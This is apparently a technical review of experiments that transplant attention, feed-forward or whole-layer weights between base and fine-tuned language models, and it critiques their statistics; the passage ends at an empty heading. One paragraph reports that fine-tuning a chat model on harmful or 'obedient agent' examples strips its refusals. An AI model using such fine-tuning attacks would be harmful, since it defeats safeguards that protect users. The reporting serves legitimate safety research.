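Based on the storage picture, Jiang and colleagues expect training on data that doesn't match the eventual task to add noise to the feed-forward layers, while changes to attention improve instruction following. Discarding the feed-forward changes should then remove the noise and keep the benefit. They tested this on Qwen1.5 (1.8 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They label the starting checkpoints "base models" in their tables, but the paper specifies the chat version of each, and the Llama 2 score on a helpfulness test matches one they list elsewhere for Llama-2-7B-chat. They therefore started from chat models, as in the Qwen-7B-chat experiment.

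Most of the runs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + c\,UV^{\top}$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices with 16 columns each, and $c$ is a fixed constant. The corrections apply to the four attention matrices and the three feed-forward matrices of every layer, but not to the embedding or the output head, and LoRA does not change the normalisation scales. Dropping the feed-forward corrections restores the old feed-forward layers. The swap is cleaner than Xu's because the transplanted attention weights still receive their input through the normalisation scales they were trained with.

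The table gives averages over seven tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. Alpaca-GPT4 is a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and CoT-Collection is a mixture of tasks with written-out reasoning.

| Starting model | Start | Alpaca-GPT4, SFT | Alpaca-GPT4, hybrid | CoT-Collection, SFT | CoT-Collection, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30.6 | 33.0 | 35.2 | 27.7 | 35.5 |
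| Qwen1.5-7B | 47.1 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 33.9 | 48.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.7 | 37.8 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.8 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 51.7 |

The hybrid beats the SFT model in all eight comparisons and the starting model in seven. But fine-tuning lowered the average score in five of the eight. Qwen1.5-7B lost 13.2 points when trained on CoT-Collection. Restoring its feed-forward layers gained 14.7 points, so about nine-tenths of the improvement made up for the loss from fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B lost 6.8 points on the same data and recovered 4.7, so its hybrid scored 2 points below the starting chat model.

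This is a different result from finding a skill in attention. If fine-tuning produces a gain and the new attention weights reproduce it in the old model, that is evidence that they carry some of the gain. If fine-tuning produces a loss and restoring the old feed-forward layers removes it, we learn that the new feed-forward weights were needed for the loss. The new attention weights may have done nothing useful at all. (A "hybrid" that restored every weight would also have beaten the SFT model in those five cases.)

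### What was damaged

The lower scores after fine-tuning may not reflect lost knowledge. The prompts for three of the tests (MMLU, the logic test LogiQA and the medical test MMedBench) tell the model to give only an option letter, while CoT-Collection trains models to write out their reasoning. After training on it, Qwen1.5-7B falls from 57.7% to 25.0% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. On CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, the prompt invites step-by-step reasoning, and the same model still scores 72.7%, down from 78.3%. The SFT model seems to have stopped following the instruction to give only a letter. If so, putting back the old feed-forward layers restored an ability to follow instructions, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to attention. Reading a few dozen of the model's answers would show whether this happened.

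The damage does not have to be in the feed-forward layers either. Jiang and colleagues also built the opposite hybrid, with fine-tuned feed-forward weights and the original attention weights. They varied how much each group of weights could change by using LoRA updates of rank 4 or 64. They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on medical questions and averaged its scores on three tests of general knowledge, where the starting model's average is 50.6.

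| LoRA rank, attention / feed-forward | SFT model | New attention, old feed-forward | Old attention, new feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 34.9 | 51.5 | 44.9 |
| 4 / 64 | 39.4 | 51.4 | 40.5 |
| 64 / 4 | 38.9 | 46.8 | 51.4 |

When attention has the larger correction, restoring the old attention weights works best, and the score is the same as TAIA's in the other two rows. So the best policy is to discard whichever correction has done more harm, and no hybrid gets more than a point above the starting model. With equal ranks TAIA does win clearly, though the feed-forward matrices are larger, so the same rank gives them more trainable numbers. (The scores in the first row also appear in the main experiments, which used rank 16, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.)

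Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream, before and after training on each of three datasets. For every dataset, the TAIA hybrid's hidden states stayed most similar to the starting model's, and it scored highest on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test. The SFT model's hidden states changed the most, and it scored lowest. After medical training, for example, average cosine similarity to the starting model was 0.96 for the hybrid and 0.79 for the SFT model, with C-Eval scores of 55.6% and 37.7%. The starting model also scores 55.6%.

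In the paper's experiments, TAIA does better than other ways of staying close to the starting model, such as penalising large weight changes during training. A simpler control would be to keep the changes to both attention and non-attention weights, but shrink them until the model is as close to its starting point as the hybrid is. If this model scored as well as the hybrid, the benefit would not be specific to attention.

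The paper also offers a mathematical argument for dropping the feed-forward changes. For small weight changes it derives bounds of the form

$$\|\Delta \mathrm{Attn}\| \le C_{\mathrm{attn}} \sum \|\Delta W\|, \qquad \|\Delta \mathrm{FFN}\| \le C_{\mathrm{ffn}} \sum \|\Delta W\|$$

and argues that $C_{\mathrm{attn}}$ is much smaller than $C_{\mathrm{ffn}}$, so that equal changes disturb the output less when they are in attention. But these are ceilings. The quantity with the higher ceiling need not be the larger one, so the argument can't establish which group disturbs a real model more.

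Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, is closer to what Xu and colleagues did, and TAIA works less well with it. Qwen1.5-7B scores 47.1 before fine-tuning and 33.7 after full fine-tuning on CoT-Collection. Restoring the original feed-forward layers raises the score to only 41.3. On MMLU, the new attention weights alone are enough to lower the hybrid's score to 35.9%, almost 22 points below the starting model.

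### The gains that remain

Some hybrids outperform the starting model. With Qwen1.5-7B trained on Alpaca-GPT4, the hybrid scores 4.2 points higher on average than the starting model, and hybrids from three training runs averaged between 51.2 and 51.4. On MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, the three hybrids varied more than the three SFT models, ranging from 25.0% to 27.0% compared with 17.9% to 18.4%. The advantage over the starting model shrinks with model size, to 1.6 points for Qwen1.5-14B and 0.6 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

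For the 7-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the improvement comes from MATH, the simpler word problems of SVAMP, and the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard. The grader for these three tests takes whatever follows the words "The answer is", so a model can improve its score by using that phrase more often. On the other four tests, the hybrid stays within 2 points of the starting model.

The smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B gives a way to check this, because Jiang and colleagues trained it on four different datasets and for two of them tested all four combinations of old and new weights. These are the MATH scores:

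| Training data | Start | New attention only | New feed-forward only | Both new (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath (mathematics) | 4.3 | 11.7 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Medical questions | 4.3 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 8.2 |

For the model trained on mathematics, the new attention weights alone raise the score by 7.4 points, the new feed-forward layers alone raise it by 3.4, and the two together raise it by 3.3, so each group does at least as well alone as both do together. The interaction is −7.4 points, with a standard error below one point even if we treat the four scores as unpaired. In the MoI experiment, by contrast, the interaction was large and positive because neither group helped without the other.

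The second row is more surprising, because medical training more than doubles the hybrid's score on competition mathematics. Hybrids from the two general datasets do about as well, at 10.8% for Alpaca-GPT4 and 9.6% for CoT-Collection. All four sets of new attention weights therefore raise the score from 4.3% to about 10 or 11%, and training on mathematics adds perhaps a point or two over training on medicine. Most of the improvement must come from something other than mathematics, such as working through a question before answering or ending with the expected phrase. The odd drop when both groups of weights are new could have a similar cause. Many OpenMath solutions contain Python code for an interpreter to run, and a model that imitates them in a plain text test may never state an answer.

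Better evidence for attention comes from tasks where fine-tuning clearly worked. In the first, Jiang and colleagues trained both Qwen models to write one-sentence summaries of news articles. They present the result as a limitation of TAIA, because the hybrid scores lower than the SFT model. On a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, fine-tuning raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2 to 34.8, and the hybrid scores 31.0. The fine-tuned attention weights alone produce about four-fifths of the gain, and the proportion is almost the same for the smaller model.

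In the second case, Llama 2 7B was trained on the largest version of CoT-Collection, which has 1.8 million examples. Its SVAMP score rose from 44.5% to 65.3%. The hybrid scored 58.1%, about two-thirds of the gain, which is the same share that Xu's sequential recipe gave on GSM8K. Neither case includes the opposite hybrid, so the new feed-forward layers alone might have done just as well.

### Training attention alone

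Jiang and colleagues also tried freezing the feed-forward layers and training only the attention weights. Like a TAIA hybrid, the resulting model had changed attention weights and original feed-forward layers. Averaged over six tests, Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 38.9 after attention-only training on OpenMath and 35.1 after attention-only training on medical questions. The TAIA hybrids scored 44.3 and 44.4, and the original model scored 42.0. Training only the feed-forward layers was no better than training only the attention weights, with scores of 38.9 and 33.9.

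Two models with the same mixture of old and trained parts can thus differ by as much as nine points, depending on how the trained parts were trained. The paper attributes this to attention having few non-linear operations and needing the feed-forward layers to find good solutions. One experiment gives this some support. The researchers trained all of the attention weights, but trained the feed-forward weights in only some of the model's 24 layers. Training the feed-forward weights in the first 18 layers produced the best hybrid, and training them in early layers helped more than training them in the same number of late ones.

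A less flattering explanation is that when everything trains together, the feed-forward corrections may absorb much of the fit to the training data, which TAIA then discards. When attention trains alone, it has to absorb all of the fit, and none is discarded. The results of a two-stage experiment fit this account. A model first trained on relevant medical data scored 64.1% on Chinese medical questions. After a second stage of training, on 20,000 general examples from CoT-Collection, its score fell to 28.7% if everything had trained and about as far, to 28.0%, if only attention had. The TAIA hybrid scored 49.7%. If this explanation is right, the attention corrections should be larger when attention trains alone, which would be easy to measure.

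### One matrix from a reasoning model

Shao and Wu used a donor that is much better at mathematics than the recipient, so their experiment tests whether swapping weights produces a real gain. The recipient was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model specialised in mathematics. The donor was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each hybrid, they replaced one type of matrix in every layer of the recipient with the donor's version. They then tested the hybrid on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

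| Taken from the donor | Accuracy | Problems solved (of 30) | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (recipient) | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| o | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| q, k and v | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| feed-forward layers | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| everything (donor) | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

Given only the donor's output projections, the recipient solves six problems, one fewer than the donor. The hybrid with the donor's q, k and v weights writes sensible but wrong solutions. The one with the donor's feed-forward layers becomes incoherent and repeats phrases about walking speeds, which makes its answers long. Shao and Wu conclude that the output projection is the most important module for reasoning, or perhaps the only one that matters.

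This result depends on the hybrid solving four more problems than the recipient. If the hybrid solved the recipient's two problems and four others, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight even when neither model was really better. By the same test, the donor's five-problem lead over the recipient isn't quite significant at the 5% level. The two scores of zero are more convincing, mainly because one of the hybrids produces visible nonsense.

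Another difficulty is that the value matrix (v) and the output projection (o) work as a pair. Replacing only o combines the new o with the old v, and replacing only q, k and v combines the new v with the old o. A drop in performance could come as easily from splitting the pair as from moving the wrong skill. A hybrid that takes all four matrices, like Jiang's, would avoid this problem. Putting the old output projection back into the donor would test whether reasoning needs the new one.

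Shao and Wu report that replacing the output projection in the 7-billion-parameter model makes its answers longer and does no harm, but no longer notably improves its results on difficult mathematics. They blame the normalisation scales, which differ more between recipient and donor at this size. When they moved the scales along with the output projection, the model still failed to reason, and they suggest that the donor's scales didn't suit the remaining old weights. That may be true, but mismatch can explain almost any failed swap, and the failure of the second swap should have counted against this explanation.

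*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives another reason to doubt it. One of its hybrids combines a reasoning model's attention with feed-forward layers from before the reasoning training. This hybrid solved 56.0% of MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and 5.0% of AIME 2025. Its answers averaged about 1,200 tokens and lacked the long solutions typical of reasoning models. Retraining only the normalisation scales on a million tokens, to fit the mixture, changed the scores to 53.8% and 6.7%, which was not enough to bring the reasoning back. The experiment isn't a direct repeat, because it replaces all of attention rather than one matrix.

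Shao and Wu's second argument for the output projection is that fine-tuning changes it so much. By total size of change, it ranks second among the matrix types in the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and first in all the larger pairs, up to 70 billion. But this undermines the swap result, because transplanting the output projection appears to work at 1.5 billion parameters and achieves nothing at 7 billion, where it changes more than any other matrix type.

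For this reason they turned to training with most modules frozen. They also tested which modules conversation depends on by disabling one type of matrix at a time in layers 5 to 30 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, either setting it to zero or filling it with random numbers. They then asked the model for a short paragraph about the importance of reading books. The model produced nonsense when they disabled the q, k or feed-forward matrices, but still wrote a sensible paragraph when they disabled the output projection or set v to zero. They conjecture that the output projection handles reasoning and the other modules handle conversation.

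Zeroing q or k probably ruined the model's answers by adding an unwanted average to the stream, rather than by removing something the model needed. If either is zero, every dot product is zero, so the softmax gives equal weight to every token so far, $a_{ij} = 1/i$, and the layer adds an indiscriminate average of the text so far. If the output projection is zero, the layer's attention step adds nothing, so its q, k and v matrices have no effect. The model could still hold a conversation in that state, so it didn't need q and k in those layers. The evidence is thin, since the published results describe a single conversation, although Shao and Wu say that others followed a similar pattern. They chose layers 5 to 30 because destroying matrices in more layers often broke the model whichever type they picked.

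### Transplants chosen by activation

In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared Google's base model Gemma-2-2B with its instruction-tuned version. They used a score to find the matrices that differed most in use and transplanted those, without choosing a component type in advance. Most were attention matrices.

The score looks at the size of each matrix's output while a model answers mathematics questions. If $h_m(t)$ is the output of matrix $m$ for the latest token at step $t$, and $d$ is its length, then

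$$b_m(t) = \frac{1}{d}\,\|h_m(t)\|_1, \qquad s(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|b_m^{*}(t) - b_m(t)|\,\big]$$

The first quantity is the average absolute value of the output's entries. The star marks the donor model, and the expectation averages over questions and steps. Yoon's team ranked all the attention and feed-forward matrices by $s(m)$ and copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 from the donor. They did not copy the embeddings, normalisation scales or output head.

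All of the top 8 matrices belonged to attention, as did 57 of the top 64 (89%). A random selection would be about 57% attention, because attention has four of the seven matrices in each layer. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the excess arises because instruction tuning changes how a model formats, extends and ends its answers, and these changes appear mainly in attention.

But these counts come from the selection, before anyone has tested a transplant, and a matrix can score high for reasons that have little to do with its weights. A matrix with identical weights in both models scores high if its inputs from earlier layers differ. Matrices with large outputs also score high more easily, because the formula doesn't divide by the outputs' usual size. And if fine-tuning changed the direction of a matrix's output but not its size, the score would be close to zero, however important the change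 was. In a different pair of models, Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, seven of the top eight matrices were from feed-forward layers, which shows how much the counts depend on such details.

The published comparison varies only the number of top-ranked matrices transplanted, and its best transplants all include both attention and feed-forward matrices. Showing that the gain comes from attention would require transplanting 64 feed-forward matrices, or 64 random ones, and getting a worse result.

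The transplants produced modest gains on 50 questions from MATH-500. When each model could write up to 512 tokens, the base model answered 3 correctly, the instruction-tuned model 15, and the best hybrid 7. With 256 tokens, the numbers were 3, 18 and 6. The four-question gain at 512 tokens is as weak statistically as Shao and Wu's four problems, and weaker still because Yoon and colleagues picked the best of five transplant sizes using the same 50 questions.

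It is also unclear how much of the gap between the two Gemma models reflects mathematical ability. The base model answered 5 questions correctly with a limit of 32 tokens, but only 3 with a limit of 512. The researchers turned off random sampling, so the longer answers should begin with the same 32 tokens. The base model must have given some correct answers and then spoiled them by continuing to write. The instruction-tuned model is better at stopping, and a transplant that transferred only this behavior would raise the score.

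### Mathematics and instruction following

On mathematics, the three studies appear to agree. In each, moving attention weights into the starting model raises its score.

| Weights moved | Test | Start | Hybrid | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all attention, Qwen1.5-7B with Alpaca-GPT4 (Jiang and colleagues) | MATH | 20.3 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| all attention, Qwen1.5-1.8B with OpenMath (Jiang and colleagues) | MATH | 4.3 | 11.7 | 7.6 |
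| output projection only, 1.5B (Shao and Wu) | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| 57 attention and 7 feed-forward matrices, Gemma-2-2B (Yoon and colleagues) | 50 MATH-500 questions | 6.0 | 14.0 | 30.0 |

The agreement is weaker than it looks. In the first two rows, the hybrid outscores its donor, so its score can't come only from the donor's skill. In the third row, moving the other three attention matrices instead reduced the score to zero. Only Jiang's team got a working model when moving new feed-forward layers alone, and this also raised the MATH score. I would rely most on the SVAMP result for Llama 2, where fine-tuning added 21 points and new attention weights alone kept two-thirds of that gain. None of the three studies covers code.

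Instruction following was tested even less directly, since no one checked whether the hybrids obeyed explicit requests. The closest test is AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges how helpful a model's open-ended answers are. Jiang and colleagues found that training on Alpaca-GPT4 cut Qwen1.5-7B's score from 24.1 to 10.4, and restoring the old feed-forward layers raised it only to 11.5. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 26.3 to 16.3 and rose to 18.3 after the same swap. Restoring these layers repaired most of the damage on the knowledge tests, but on AlpacaEval the new attention weights are enough to cause most of it. This fits the idea that attention strongly affects how a model answers, although the effect in these two models was harmful.

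Refusals follow the opposite pattern. The same team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from zero to 84.6%. Restoring the original feed-forward layers cut that rate to 8.3%. A second attack used ten examples that present the model as an absolutely obedient agent, and the same restoration cut its success rate from 93.3% to 30.8%. The new attention weights alone produced between a tenth and a third of the increase in harmful answers, so most of the increase depended on the feed-forward changes.

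The other two studies provide only hints. Shao and Wu noticed that their hybrids often gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies through a chat interface but produced coherent text when continuing a passage, and they used text continuation for their tests. They suspect that the hybrids failed to process the system prompt correctly. The Gemma transplant brought a base model's weights closer to those of an instruction-tuned one, so it is the nearest of the three to a test of instruction following, but it measured only the number of correct answers in the required box.

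## Swaps by layer, token position and parameter subset

The swaps described so far moved one kind of weight at every layer and used it for every token. Other researchers have moved whole layers, switched weights partway through a sentence, or restored a scattered half of the fine-tuned matrices. Sun and colleagues worked at the finer level of single attention heads and neurons. These experiments are a useful comparison for the attention swaps, because if an arbitrary half of the new weights preserves most of a gain, it is less impressive that the new attention weights do too.

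### Blocks of whole layers

Moving a whole layer keeps its attention weights, feed-forward weights and normalisation scales together, so any mismatch must arise between layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) replaced blocks of layers in base models with those from the SFT versions, and vice versa. They used Mistral-7B and OLMo2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because the fine-tuned versions had been through only SFT.

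The scores follow an inverted U. Replacing early or late layers lowers performance, and replacing middle layers occasionally raises it, but the effects are tiny. For the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, replacing the last fifth lowers it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raises it by 0.3. Even on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of 0.4 points. Comparing the two versions question by question would shrink the error, but differences this small are still weak evidence about any single block. Zhao's team finds the same shape across other benchmarks and models, which gives the pattern some support, and attributes the small effects to how similar the two versions are internally.

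The middle layers' attention weights also changed less than those of the last layers. In a separate fine-tuning run, Zhao and colleagues measured the total change in each layer's q, k, v and o matrices. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last layers. This measure excludes the feed-forward matrices, so it can't be used to tell whether they changed more than attention did. But it does show that the last layers are not necessarily useful in a swap just because their attention weights changed a lot.

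The team suspects that late layers are tightly coupled to their neighbours, while new knowledge is stored in the middle layers. To test this, they trained small LoRA adapters in only some fifths of the network, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K with adapters in the second fifth alone, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. These effects are far larger than those of the swaps, but they show where a model learns well when training is restricted to certain layers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer and may store the same skill elsewhere.

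### Mathematics layers and language layers

In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) swapped layers because they wanted models that could do mathematics in Swahili, Bengali, Telugu and Japanese, for which mathematics training data is scarce. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English word problems to make "math experts", and separately on general instructions in each language, without any mathematics, to make "language experts". Then they combined layers from a math expert and a language expert.

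To decide which layers to take, they calculated the average absolute change in each row of every matrix and counted the rows whose average was above a threshold. In the language experts, the attention matrices changed most, especially in the first and last couple of layers, and the feed-forward matrices stayed below the threshold until the last few layers. In the math experts, the first 16 of the 32 layers hardly changed. In the last 16, the attention matrices changed substantially and the feed-forward matrices changed "quite a bit".

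The balance between attention and feed-forward changes depended on the training data, and training on mathematics changed both. The published maps use a threshold of $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ for a Japanese expert and $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ for a math expert. Because the thresholds differ, the maps show where each expert changed most, but not whether one expert's feed-forward layers changed more than the other's.

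Bandarkar and colleagues also tested how much of the math experts' training they could undo. When they restored the rows that had changed least, they had to keep more than 70 to 80% of the updated parameters to preserve the improvement. Restoring by position worked better for their purposes, since the math experts kept their gains with the first five layers and the last two back at their original values. Those seven layers are 22% of the model's 32, about the same share as they could restore by row. The first five layers had barely changed, so restoring them did almost nothing. The last two are more informative because they belong to the half that did change.

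The final hybrids take those outer layers from a language expert and the middle layers from a math expert. On MGSM, a translated version of GSM8K, the hybrids beat the separate experts and other ways of merging them by 10% on average across the four languages. The researchers also averaged the two experts' weights in a few layers at each boundary, expecting that an abrupt change would cause trouble, but found no statistically significant benefit. They suggest that the experts hadn't trained long enough for their weights to diverge, and that longer training or a higher learning rate would make the averaged layers necessary.

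The math and language experts share only their starting model, yet their layers work together without repair, which shows that parts can be compatible without having been trained together. Xu's MoI hybrid combines a model with one fine-tuned directly from it, which should be easier, but it also splits every layer between the two models.

### Hybrids at every depth

Learning rate affects how well layers combine, at least early in training. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech-recognition models, Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed-LLM, on recordings of five Chinese dialects. They trained only the text decoder, a transformer with 28 or 36 layers. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, all three models became much worse within the first few updates. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM then recovered, but MiMo-Audio did not.

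For each of the first ten updates, the researchers cut the decoder at every possible depth $n$ and built both hybrids:

$$\big[\text{old layers } 1..n,\ \text{new layers } n{+}1..L\big], \qquad \big[\text{new layers } 1..n,\ \text{old layers } n{+}1..L\big]$$

This experiment uses the same four-model design as the Qwen-7B-chat experiment, but swaps lower and upper layers instead of attention and non-attention weights. The hybrids performed worst around the peak of the collapse, at depths that varied between models and from one update to the next. By the tenth update the mismatch had shrunk. At $10^{-5}$ the curves were generally smoother, especially for FireRed-LLM. At $10^{-3}$, where no model recovered, the damage spread across the whole network and no consistent group of old layers could repair it.

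Wang and colleagues describe this as incompatibility between old and new layers, but the fine-tuned model itself performs badly during a collapse, so a hybrid may perform badly just because it contains that model's layers. If the layers were incompatible, the hybrid would do worse than both of its parent models. This would be clearest with a fully trained model that works well, but they tested hybrids only from the first ten updates.

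Their results still bear on the earlier suggestion that MoI's interaction came from larger weight changes. MoI's learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$ lies between the two at which these models behaved so differently. However, the recovering models had probably moved further from their starting weights by the tenth update than at the peak of the collapse, and their hybrids worked better. The direction of a change must matter as well as its size. (The speech models also trained without the usual gradual increase in learning rate, which makes early disruption more likely.)

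### Attention weights, one block at a time

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, moved only the attention weights q, k, v and o, in blocks of layers. They studied consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer to a multiple-choice question with and without a remark such as "I believe the answer is B". Chat models often switch to B after such a remark, even when they would otherwise have answered correctly.

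They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this method. BCT trains the model to give the same answers with the cue as it gave without it. ACT trains the residual stream to match its state without the cue, and AttCT does the same for attention patterns. All three trained LoRA corrections to attention matrices only (q, k, v and o for BCT, q and v for the others). Copying all the attention weights would therefore copy the entire fine-tuned model, so the experiment can't compare attention with other components, but it can show how a change known to lie in attention is distributed across layers.

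The four blocks are defined by their position relative to a "circuit", a few attention heads that carry the cue to the answer. Two blocks come before the circuit, one contains it and one comes after. Gupta and colleagues copied each block from the trained model into the original and tested the hybrid on questions where the original had given in to the cue. If $h$ is the share of these questions on which a model still follows the cue, the score is

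$$r = \frac{1 - h_{\text{hybrid}}}{1 - h_{\text{trained}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the hybrid resists the cue as often as the fully trained model.

| Model and method | First block | Second block | Circuit | After circuit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BCT | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.96 |
| Llama, ACT | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.62 |
| Llama, AttCT | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.63 |
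| Gemma, BCT | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.52 |
| Gemma, ACT | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.38 |

The sums all exceed 1 because either of two blocks can be enough to fix the answer to the same question. For Llama with ACT, the first block alone achieves 73% of the fix and the second alone achieves 70%. Testing only the first block could therefore wrongly suggest that the other blocks account for just the remaining 27%.

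A simple model of this overlap is that each block independently has a chance $r_b$ of fixing a question, and that one success is enough. Together the blocks would then fix

$$1 - \prod_b (1 - r_b)$$

which is 93% for Llama with ACT and between 85% and 96% across the table, not far from the 100% that copying every block must give. MoI's two groups of weights showed the opposite pattern on GSM8K.

Part of the overlap comes from scoring each answer as a complete success or failure. A partial change can be enough to flip an answer, and the rest of the change then adds nothing to the score. Gupta's team also measured how far the probability of the cued answer fell. On that measure, the four shares for Llama with ACT add up to 1.24.

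The scores also don't show which questions a hybrid gets right. With the first block from BCT, the Llama hybrid resists the cue 71% as often as the trained model, but it fixes only 51% of the questions that the trained model fixed. Xu and colleagues published only totals, so we can't tell whether their hybrids solve some of the problems that the SFT model newly solved or different ones.

Swapping the block that contains the circuit reproduces little of the fix, even though the block's heads carry the cue. Most of the fix for ACT and AttCT comes from earlier layers, which presumably change what those heads receive. Swaps locate the weights that training changed, which can differ from the weights that carry out the behaviour.

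The fourth method, RMCT, uses reinforcement learning and trains the feed-forward layers and the output head as well as attention. Gupta's team left it out of the swap because moving only the attention weights would transfer only part of the training. RMCT would have been the interesting case for comparing attention with everything else, because it trains both.

Merging LoRA corrections into weights stored in 16-bit precision changed the results of 48 of the 51 trained models by more than the team's preset tolerance, apparently because rounding erased some small changes. The Llama block swap led to the same conclusions with or without this rounding, but rounding can remove part of a gain before any weights are swapped.

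### Switching weights between tokens

A hybrid need not use the same weights for the whole text. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, choose again at every token. For component $c$ at position $t$, the model uses

$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{old}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{new}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

where the researcher sets each switch $\gamma_c(t)$ in advance. The program loads the chosen weights, processes one token, and stores that token's keys and values. It then loads the weights for the next token, which can attend to the stored keys and values even if different weights produced them.

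The team fine-tuned four small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1 2B) on invented facts about films, such as which two actors had appeared together. They generated 1,000 sets of facts and wrote each as five short article passages and five sentences or question-answer pairs. A typical test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", which the model should complete with the right co-star.

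First they switched all the weights at chosen positions. Using the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the final token ("Brad Pitt" and the last "with" in the example) nearly matched the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those positions left accuracy near zero, no better than before fine-tuning. This held for all four models. So the new weights affect accuracy at only a few positions in the sentence, although an ordinary swap would apply them to every token.

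Nief and colleagues distinguish two routes to the answer, which they call enrichment and recall. In enrichment, the model adds the new fact to the residual stream while it processes the actor's name, and the old weights can then carry the fact forward and use it. In recall, the old weights process the name and the new weights retrieve the co-star at the final token. In some models and prompts, either route is enough on its own. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the other two models, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment.

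Enrichment also shows that old and new attention weights can work together. When only the actor's name gets the new weights, the old model's queries must work with the new model's keys and values. They do so even after fine-tuning for ten passes through the training data at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. A milder run, at a tenth of that rate and with ordinary text mixed in, gave the same general pattern, but either route alone was weaker.

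The scoring is generous, however. A completion counts as correct if the first token of the right name is among the model's five most probable next tokens. In one example with Gemma, using new weights only at the final token, "John" had a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta" had 0.8%, which counted as a success because "Uta" ranked fifth. The overall pattern is the same with stricter and looser cut-offs, but each route alone looks weaker under the stricter ones.

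They repeated the position tests on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after Gemma. Swapping weights at the first actor and the final token together again came close to full performance, and swapping them at all the other positions together had no effect. The separate routes were weaker than with the invented facts.

### The output projection and the feed-forward layers together

To find out which components recall facts, Nief's team had to separate learning a fact from learning how to answer this sort of question. They used the "reversal curse", a known weakness of language models. A model trained on sentences in which Tom Cruise always comes before Josh Hartnett learns to name Hartnett when given Cruise, but not the reverse. This model learns the task without learning the fact in the direction being tested. The team called it the task model and compared it with a relation model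 trained on both directions.

The researchers then moved weights from the relation model to the task model at the final token only. In Gemma and Llama, moving the output projection and the feed-forward layers recovered nearly as much performance as moving all of attention and the feed-forward layers. Restricting the transplant to the last quarter of the layers still recovered most of the performance. Moving the feed-forward layers without the output projection cut accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama, which surprised the researchers.

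The q, k and v matrices hardly mattered in that comparison because both models had already been trained on the task. When the team started from a model trained on neither the task nor the facts, they also had to swap in the task model's q, k and v weights, both at the first actor's name and at the final token. Training on the task in general was enough to produce these weights, while the specific fact depended on the output projection and the feed-forward layers.

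This partly supports the view that feed-forward layers store facts, since they are essential for recalling a new fact. But the matrix that works with them is part of attention. Consistent with this, Ndubuaku and colleagues found that in models without feed-forward layers, the attention output projection stored some of the content that those layers would otherwise hold.

This suggests one way both hybrids in the Qwen-7B-chat experiment could fail. Xu's split puts the new output projections (o) and the new feed-forward layers in different hybrids. If a new ability needs output projections and feed-forward layers that match, neither hybrid would improve but the full model would improve a lot, as happened with MoI on GSM8K. This is only a hypothesis, because recalling a co-star is much simpler than solving a word problem, but a third swap that moves o together with the feed-forward layers would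 test it directly.

### Undoing half of the changes

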